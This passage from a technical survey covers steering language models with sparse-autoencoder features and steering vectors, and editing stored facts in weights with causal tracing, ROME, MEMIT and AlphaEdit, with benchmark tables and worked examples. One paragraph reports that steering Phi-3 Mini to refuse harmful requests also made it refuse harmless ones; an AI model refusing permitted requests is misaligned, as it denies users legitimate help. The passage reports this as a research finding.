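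Steering between −5 and 5 lowered the model's scores on the knowledge tests only slightly. Outside that range, accuracy dropped sharply, and at some settings the model became unusable. The researchers were surprised that the limits were about the same for all 29 features. If the units are the same as in the earlier paper, the Golden Gate demonstration, which used a setting of 10, was well outside the usable range.

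Within the range, some edits had the expected effect. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, while raising one for left-wing ideologies reduced them by 47%. Raising a feature for multiple perspectives and balance from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17%.

Other effects did not follow from the labels:

| Feature raised from −5 to 5 | Measure | Change |
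|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13% |
| Anti-abortion views | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9% |

The change in the first row is on target, but its direction might surprise a reader of the label. An example from Templeton and colleagues suggests why. Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model gave some completions with "she" and some with "he". With the same feature at five times its maximum, the model generated an explanation that such sentences usually continue with "she" because nursing has historically been a female profession. The feature made the model discuss gender stereotypes, which a bias test may score as bias.

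Steering also had unexpected off-target effects. The anti-abortion feature does not appear to be active in texts about immigration, yet steering it changed answers on that subject more than steering the immigration feature did. In the terms used earlier, its label was observationally faithful but not interventionally faithful. Anthropic concludes that the contexts in which a feature is active do not reliably predict the effects of steering it.

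The measurements were noisy because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. They steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, so some of the effect may come from a distorted reading of the question. In a preliminary comparison, prompts written to influence the political answers had off-target effects similar to those of steering, which suggests that these effects come partly from how the model associates opinions with one another.

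*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar drawback for Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. Steering it to refuse harmful requests also made it refuse more harmless ones and lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning. The steered model refused none of the benchmark questions, so over-refusal does not explain the lower scores.

### AxBench

These studies did not establish whether SAE features steer a model better than simpler methods do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AxBench*, to test this. They used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from the labels of published SAE features, so each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it.

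The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three criteria: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}}+\frac{1}{\text{instruction}}+\frac{1}{\text{fluency}}},$$

and is 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent answer that is full of bridges but ignores the question therefore earns nothing. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions, kept the best one and scored it on five others.

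The simplest alternative to an SAE is a *difference in means*, which takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the steering direction. The other methods in the table below are prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and LoRA, the fine-tuning method used as a comparison for weight decomposition. Detection is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Both columns are averages over the four layers.

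| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting beat the SAE features on 94.5% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win. A new method by Wu and colleagues, which learns one direction for both detection and steering, scored 0.543. Adding a single direction can therefore work much better than the SAE features did. For every method, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well.

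Some of the SAEs' poor performance comes from their labels, which were generated automatically and many of which describe particular words rather than broader ideas. This is still a problem for someone who wants to edit an explanation, because the label is the part they read. But better labels may not be enough. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to pick the feature that best detected each concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering got slightly worse. The linear probe, a classifier trained to recognise the concept in activations, was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE features chosen by either method.

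### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad and colleagues explain this by distinguishing *input features*, which respond to a pattern in the text, from *output features*, which make the model write something recognisable. To tell them apart, they multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are those the feature would promote if it acted directly on the output.

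The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also among these 20. For the output score, the researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest and calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it.

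A feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Moderate steering did not produce the word, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Among the 6,800 features that Arad and colleagues sampled from the two Gemma models, high input scores were concentrated in the early layers and high output scores in the later ones, and few features scored high on both.

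They then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, using only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with selected features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

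Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their selected features with the scores in the original paper. Their rerun without selection scored much higher than the original, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Compared with the rerun, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

The filter also makes the scores harder to compare, because the average covers only concepts whose features passed, whereas the scores for prompting and LoRA cover all of them. Filtering doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose feature failed. Still, it takes only one forward pass per feature to find out which labels to distrust before editing.

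### Better labels and combined features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to improve the labels. They ran Gemma-2-9B on Stack Exchange posts, which users tag with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on posts with one tag and seldom on others. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, then steered with the 50 best matches. For several of the forums, these features performed about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline but worse than prompting. On the concept score alone, they nearly matched prompting.

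Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference. This is hard to reconcile with the AxBench result, where choosing features by detection did not help. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues had to pick a feature for every concept on a list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the clearest matches. They also tuned the strength for each feature on more answers. The result supports the limited conclusion that some labels predict the effect of steering well and that a careful procedure can find them.

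Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and see its use mainly in checking what a feature represents.

Much recent work steers with several features at once instead of one. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a common approach that compares SAE activations on examples with and without the wanted behaviour, then combines the features that differ most into one direction. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that the features with the best statistical scores don't form the best set. As they increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500, steering success levelled off or fell. When they replaced the lower half of the top 100 with random picks from a slightly wider list, some of the resulting sets worked better than the original.

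SAEs often split one idea among several similar features, and only some of these score well. Liu and colleagues therefore added features whose directions resemble those of the best-scoring ones, which brought gains ranging from almost nothing to 4.5 percentage points.

Their comparison with the plain difference between two sets of activations is more informative. The table gives success rates in percent before they added similar features. For SAE features, it gives the range across four ways of choosing them.

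| Model and task | No steering | Plain difference | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 45.1–65.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, less toxic text | 62.8 | 67.9 | 72.3–80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.4–50.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, less toxic text | 62.5 | 70.8 | 71.3–73.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, conflicting knowledge | 41.1 | 60.3 | 58.5–59.8 |

Combined SAE features were usually better than the plain difference, sometimes by a wide margin, but were slightly worse on the last task. The comparison did not include prompting.

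SAE steering has therefore become considerably more competitive since AxBench. With selected features it can approach LoRA, and with combined features it often beats a simple difference vector, but prompting still does better wherever researchers have included it in these comparisons. The models tested had at most 9 billion parameters and were released in 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for current models. Combining features also weakens the explanation, because an edit to a hundred features, weighted by statistics from labelled examples, is no longer an edit to one readable item with a predicted effect.

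### The same vector on different inputs

An average success rate can hide prompts on which steering does nothing or backfires. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) was the first study to measure this variation prompt by prompt, using vectors built from contrasting examples. Some concepts could not be steered at all, and some vectors produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. Success often depended on superficial details, such as which token stood for the desired answer and where it appeared. Steering is usually meant to produce behaviour that the model does not normally show, and vectors tended to transfer less well in those cases.

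A 2026 study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), traces much of the variation to the examples that define the vector. Each pair $j$ of contrasting examples gives a difference of activations $\mathbf{d}_j$, and the steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ is the average of these differences. Directional agreement measures how closely the individual differences point the same way as the average:

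$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos(\mathbf{d}_j, \mathbf{v}).$$

The differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to (1, 0), with an agreement of 0.995. The differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same average, but their agreement is only 0.71, so the average poorly describes what changes in any single example. Across datasets, higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer inputs on which steering backfired. The lengths of the differences were much less erratic than their directions, so the main problem was inconsistent direction rather than a badly chosen strength.

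Experimenters can use this as a warning sign before they steer, at least with vectors made from pairs of examples. A single SAE feature has no such pairs, so they would have to collect examples before applying the same check.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the geometry of activations to group the prompts on which steering did not produce the target word. In the most common group, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the type of task, the activation already pointed away from the steering direction before steering. The paper interprets this to mean that the model does not represent the concept for those prompts, so there is nothing for the vector to strengthen. In another 10% to 27% of failures, small changes to the activation had large and erratic effects later in the network. The groups overlapped considerably, so these percentages are rough.

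### Removing a language

Even when steering improves the measured behaviour, it may do so for a reason the explanation did not predict. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined a method meant to improve mathematical reasoning in many languages. The idea behind it is that differences between languages act as noise in the model's middle layers, so that removing them should help the model reason. The directions come from average activations on the same problems in eleven languages, not from an SAE, but the operation is the removal described above, extended to several directions:

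$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \lambda\, UU^{\top}\mathbf{h}.$$

The columns of $U$ are the directions to remove, and $\lambda$ is the strength. By default, Punglia and colleagues suppress these directions in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and amplify them in the last layers, where the model has to express its answer in a particular language.

They tested 37 versions on school-level maths problems and checked whether each answer was correct and whether it was in the language of the question. The table shows the results, in percent, for the unedited model, the most accurate version and the version with the most answers that met both conditions.

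| Edit | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten directions, strength 0.5 | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| One direction, strength 1 | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

The most accurate version scored about three points higher than the unedited model, but nearly a fifth of its answers were in the wrong language. As a result, fewer of its answers were both correct and in the right language. The narrower edit improved the combined score by 1.6 points, though some of that gain may be luck because it was the best of 37 versions tested on the same problems.

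Prompts alone can produce a similar trade-off. Punglia and colleagues left each problem in its original language but gave the worked examples and the cue for the answer in Chinese. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 3.42 points, while the share of its answers in the right language fell by 95 points. The activation edit may have helped in the same way, by moving the model towards a language in which it does maths more easily.

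The edit also did not remove language information from the activations, although its description implies that it did. After projecting out the directions at full strength, the researchers trained new classifiers on what was left, and these still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. The information remained available by another route, much as in the toy system where a second node carried the input. However, each classifier worked on a single layer, so the results don't establish whether the model used the information that remained.

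Punglia and colleagues tested another model, GLM-Z1, without editing its activations. They kept the English examples and added an instruction to answer in the language of the question. Compared with the original prompts, accuracy rose from 70.76% to 74.62%, and the share of answers in the right language rose from 94.53% to 97.02%.

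## Locating a fact in the weights and rewriting it

Unlike steering, a permanent correction requires changing weights, and an engineer has to choose which of several billion to change. A claim about where the network stores a fact can guide this choice, such as the claim that the MLP in a certain layer stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. If the claim is right, editing that MLP should change the answer, and editing another MLP should work less well. Experiments have largely confirmed the first prediction but not the second.

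### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced *causal tracing*, a method for locating facts, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model must supply the object.

Tracing takes three kinds of run. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt and the experimenters save all its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which hides what the prompt is about and makes "Seattle" much less likely. The third run also starts from the noisy subject, but at one token and one layer the experimenters put the saved clean activation back. Later layers then compute as usual. The *indirect effect* of that activation is the probability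 it recovers:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy subject, one clean activation}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy subject}).$$

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where a clean activation helps most.

Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements it completes correctly. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one activation in the last layers, at the end of the prompt, recovered much of this loss, as expected, since the model is about to answer there. Restoring one in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, also recovered some of it, which was less expected. At layer 15, this recovered 8.7 percentage points on average.

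The researchers restored MLP and attention outputs separately to find out which sublayers were responsible. Restoring the output of a single sublayer had almost no effect, so they restored outputs across ten neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The evidence for MLPs therefore points to a band of layers rather than one layer.

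### MLP layers as key-value stores

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a non-linear function, turns the MLP's input into a vector $\mathbf{k}$. The second, $W$, turns $\mathbf{k}$ into the output $\mathbf{v} = W\mathbf{k}$, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat $\mathbf{k}$ as a *key* that identifies the subject and $\mathbf{v}$ as a *value* that contains its properties. On this view, at the last token of "Space Needle", the middle MLPs map the key to a value that includes "Seattle". Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt.

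One matrix $W$ can store many such pairs. If the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are the values, training should have brought $W$ close to the matrix that minimises $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$, the total squared error over all pairs.

Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit could succeed in a layer that did not previously store the fact, which would weaken the link between where a fact is stored and where it can be edited.

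### The rank-one update

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), inserts a new key-value pair $(\mathbf{k}_*, \mathbf{v}_*)$ into the matrix $W$ of one MLP. The researchers compute the key and value before changing any weights. To get the key, they place the subject after 50 short random texts and average the resulting keys. To get the value, they use gradient descent to search for an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing its predictions after "Space Needle is a".

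The new matrix $\hat W$ has to return the new value exactly while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W\mathbf{k}_* = \mathbf{v}_*.$$

The standard way to solve this is to add the constraint to the objective with a vector of multipliers $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$:

$$L = \tfrac12\lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 - \boldsymbol{\Lambda}^{\top}(\hat W\mathbf{k}_* - \mathbf{v}_*).$$

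Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives

$$\hat W KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \boldsymbol{\Lambda}\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}.$$

The old matrix minimises the same error without the constraint, so $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. Subtracting this equation and writing $C = KK^{\top}$ leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \boldsymbol{\Lambda}\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}$. We then multiply by $C^{-1}$ and choose $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$ so that the constraint holds:

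$$\hat W = W + \boldsymbol{\Lambda}(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\top}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\Lambda} = \frac{\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*}{\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*}.$$

The update is one column vector times one row vector, so its rank is one. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text.

The same formula gives the effect on any other key $\mathbf{k}$:

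$$(\hat W - W)\mathbf{k} = (\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*)\,\frac{\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k}}{\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*}.$$

The other key receives a fraction of the intended change, and that fraction is zero only when $\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k} = 0$.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose that a value has just two entries, a score for Seattle and a score for Paris. The layer stores three buildings, with the keys (1, 0) for the Space Needle, (1, 1) for building B and (0, 1) for building C. Then

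$$W = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Needle's value is (4, 0), so the model answers Seattle. We want (0, 4) instead, a change of (−4, 4). Since $C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_* = (\tfrac23, -\tfrac13)$ and $\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_* = \tfrac23$, the update is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-4\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\4&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

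The table compares this with a simpler update that leaves out $C$ and uses $\mathbf{k}_*$ itself as the row vector.

| Building | Value before | After ROME | After the update without $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Building B (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (2, 3) | (0, 5) |
| Building C (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, −1) | (0, 1) |

Building B's key overlaps with the Needle's, so B receives half of the change, and its answer also switches from Seattle to Paris. Without $C$, B would have received all of the change. But with $C$, ROME also alters building C, whose key does not overlap with the Needle's. The method minimises the total squared change to B and C, which falls from 32 to 16, but the edit now affects two buildings instead of one.

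Real MLPs have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to separate keys. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. After single edits to GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more likely than the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was still more likely in 75.4% of prompts, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%.

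They also tried ROME at every layer. On average, edits generalised best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, roughly where tracing had found the strongest effects. They took this match as confirmation of where the model stores facts.

### Spreading edits over layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) present in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together. For one layer, its update is

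$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}.$$

Here $K_1$ contains the new keys, $R$ contains the differences between the wanted and current values, and $C_0$ is the estimated covariance of the old keys, scaled by a number that sets how much the old facts count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME and MEMIT both aim to add new facts while preserving old ones, but ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows some error in it to better preserve the old facts. In the two-by-two example with $C_0 = C$, MEMIT's formula would move the Needle's value only 40% of the way, to (2.4, 1.6), and the answer would still be Seattle.

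MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, tracing suggested layers 3 to 8. The method first finds an activation at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply one-sixth of the required change, runs the model again, and edits layer 4 to supply one-fifth of what is still missing. This continues up to layer 8, which supplies the remainder. The method reruns the model because each edit changes the inputs to later layers.

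After 10,000 real facts were inserted into GPT-J, the model answered 96.7% of the questions about them correctly. When the same facts were inserted one after another with ROME, it answered 21.0% correctly.

### Projecting edits away from other facts

AlphaEdit tries to give the old facts firmer protection. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 facts in a matrix $K_0$ and look for directions that none of these keys uses. They are the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ whose eigenvalue is zero. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat U$, the matrix $P = \hat U\hat U^{\top}$ projects any update $\Delta$ onto the unused directions, so that

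$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

The values of the protected facts therefore stay exactly the same. The method then finds the update of the form $\Delta P$ that best stores the new facts, while penalising large updates and changes to earlier edits.

In the two-by-two example, AlphaEdit could not protect all three keys and still make the edit, because together they span the plane. If we protect only building B, the row vector has to be (1, −1), whose product with B's key is zero. If we also ignore the penalty on size, the Needle moves to (0, 4) and B stays at (4, 1), but C moves from (0, 1) to (4, −3), twice the change that ROME caused. The guarantee covers only the facts in $K_0$ and any others whose keys are linear combinations of theirs.

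The guarantee is also only approximate in practice. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero.

AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same success rate, but found that AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer models and that its protection of the model's other knowledge weakened after about 5,000 edits. They attribute the uneven results to the locating step's assumptions about architecture. If the method reads the keys from the wrong token or module, its projection protects the wrong directions.

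### Testing the location fact by fact

In the ROME experiments, the tracing and editing results matched when averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they also match for individual facts, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the range of layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

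For each fact, the researchers used ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured how far the edit raised the probability of the false answer:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

An edit that raises this probability from 0.20 to 0.92 scores 0.9. The measure of location is the share of the lost probability that tracing recovered at the same layer. Tracing restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers, and the measure uses the token where this had the largest effect.

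If edits worked best where the model stores a fact, the two measures should rise together. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues then used regression to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each measure explained.

| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
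| Both | 94.8% |

Once we know which layer ROME edited, the tracing effect explains only 0.1 percentage points more of the variance in edit success. The result also held for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL, for several other measures of edit success, and for a method that locates facts by setting activations to zero.

The regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost all the edits worked. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others. Even so, the results don't support the location claim, since edits also succeeded at layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

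### Changing the task to match the tracing

Hase and colleagues considered whether tracing might predict the success of other kinds of edit. Inserting a false answer differs from tracing in input, target and aim, so they added four tasks that resemble tracing more closely.

| Task | Input | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Normal prompt | Make a false answer more likely |
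| Tracing reversal | Normal prompt | Make the answer from the corrupted run more likely |
| Fact erasure | Normal prompt | Make the true answer less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal prompt | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Prompt with a noisy subject | Make the true answer more likely |

They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers. Editing five layers let them match the edited layers exactly to the five restored during tracing.

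The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% across all combinations. Because the choice of layer left much of the variation unexplained, the second set of experiments is stronger evidence than the first.

The link was clearest in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3%. The noisy input probably explains the link, because fact amplification has the same aim but no noise. Even in fact forcing, always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. The task also has little practical use, because it makes a model name the right city for a subject it cannot identify.

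### Why tracing and editing might disagree

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing finds activations that carry information about the fact during a run, while editing requires knowing where a weight change would best alter the answer, so both results can be correct. Tracing has helped editing somewhat by drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from language models, similarly treats evidence about location as one input to the choice of where to intervene.

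A related explanation is that an edit can override information without replacing it. If layer 16 adds 3 to the score for Seattle in the residual stream, an edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to the score for Paris can make the model answer Paris without changing layer 16. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", which is close to the conjecture in the ROME paper. But they find this puzzling, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream. The ROME paper cites earlier work for the opposite claim, that layers can be swapped with little effect. An edit might also activate a pathway that the model does not normally use.

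Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a clear case in which edits at many different locations work. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, units that work in parallel within each layer. An earlier method selects the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true from false answers and steers the model at those heads. With that method, the selected heads worked far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each set of heads, 16 random heads often worked just as well as the selected ones, and about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads.

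They then optimised edits to 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five of these edits matched the fine-tuned model, although none of the five heads was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. A successful edit at one location is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is located there, unless researchers also show that equally well-designed edits fail elsewhere.

The tracing method could also be unreliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt moved the traced location of the Eiffel Tower's city from layer 16 to layer 12 or layer 20. If one fact has three locations, an editor cannot use tracing to choose a single layer. These are only a few examples, however, and other methods do agree with tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with a method that uses gradients and one that disables MLPs. It tested them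 on LLaDA and Dream, language models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, and found rank correlations with tracing between 0.90 and 0.98.

Agreement on location still didn't guarantee that tracing results would correlate with edit success. Across layers, the correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Edits to Dream kept working well across many layers where the tracing effect had declined.

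### Whether better locations help

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that tracing finds the wrong part of the mechanism. Tracing measures effects on the output, so it may favour components that extract and format the answer over those that first supply the fact. Methods that focus on output could agree with one another and still miss the source of the fact.

Guo and colleagues looked for the source of facts about which sport an athlete plays, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At each layer, they trained a classifier to predict the sport from the model's activations, and selected the MLPs where its accuracy rose steeply. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs so that the model would give a different sport. For comparison, they edited the same number of parameters at sites chosen by tracing.

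The difference became clear when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions. The models edited at the lookup layers gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than the models edited elsewhere. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models edited at traced sites recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for those edited at the lookup layers. But when the task was to change the sport of every athlete in one category, most locations worked about equally well.

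Two other papers report better results from more careful localisation. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons, and reports better edit success and locality than other methods that locate a fact before editing it. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, 2025) reports that a better way of choosing parameters improved the trade-off between forgetting and accuracy.

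The opposing evidence comes from *unlearning*, the removal of selected knowledge from a trained model. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) concluded from controlled experiments that removal does not depend on finding the right parameters. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), changing randomly selected regions worked equally well.

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so a failed comparison may mean either that location is unimportant or that the method found the wrong location. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) addressed this by planting facts in known weights. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

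They then applied three existing unlearning methods, including AlphaEdit, and measured how well the size or direction of each weight change distinguished the planted weights from the rest. Guessing would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915, although the existing method suppressed the addresses almost as well.

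Using the correct location helped when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the addresses by fine-tuning the models on other people's details. Models edited with the restricted method leaked the fewest addresses, but the best existing method protected phone numbers and driving licences equally well.

These experiments show that a correct location can help when one exists, but ordinary training may not confine a fact to particular weights. The planted weights were also scattered at random through almost all the layers, so a method that selects whole layers could hardly isolate them. The near-chance scores therefore don't measure how well such methods locate facts in ordinary models.

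Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, studied two existing language models and identified vectors in their weights that seemed to encode particular concepts. They found that existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model ran. Directly disabling the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to extract it.

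## What else changes when weights are edited

ROME and its successors usually make a model give the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. But a model that now places the Space Needle in Paris should also change some of its other answers, such as which river flows nearby, and keep its answers about other buildings. The usual tests check only a small part of these other answers.

### Efficacy, generalisation and locality

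Suppose an engineer wants the answer $y^*$ to the prompt $x^*$. Let $f(x)$ be the model's most likely answer to a prompt before the edit, and $f'(x)$ its most likely answer afterwards. *Efficacy* is the share of edits for which $f'(x^*) = y^*$. *Generalisation* is the share of paraphrases $P$ that also get the new answer, and locality is the share of unrelated prompts $U$ whose answers stay the same:

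$$G = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\mathbf{1}[f'(x) = y^*], \qquad L = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}\mathbf{1}[f'(x) = f(x)].$$

The usual scoring on CounterFact, the dataset from the ROME paper, is more lenient. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and a similar subject counts as unaffected if its true answer stays more probable than the new one.

The difference matters in this hypothetical edit, which moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. The table gives the probabilities of Seattle, Tacoma and Paris, in that order.

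| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle is in the city of | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.85 |
| To see the Space Needle, travel to | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.40, 0.35 |
| Building B is in the city of | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 |

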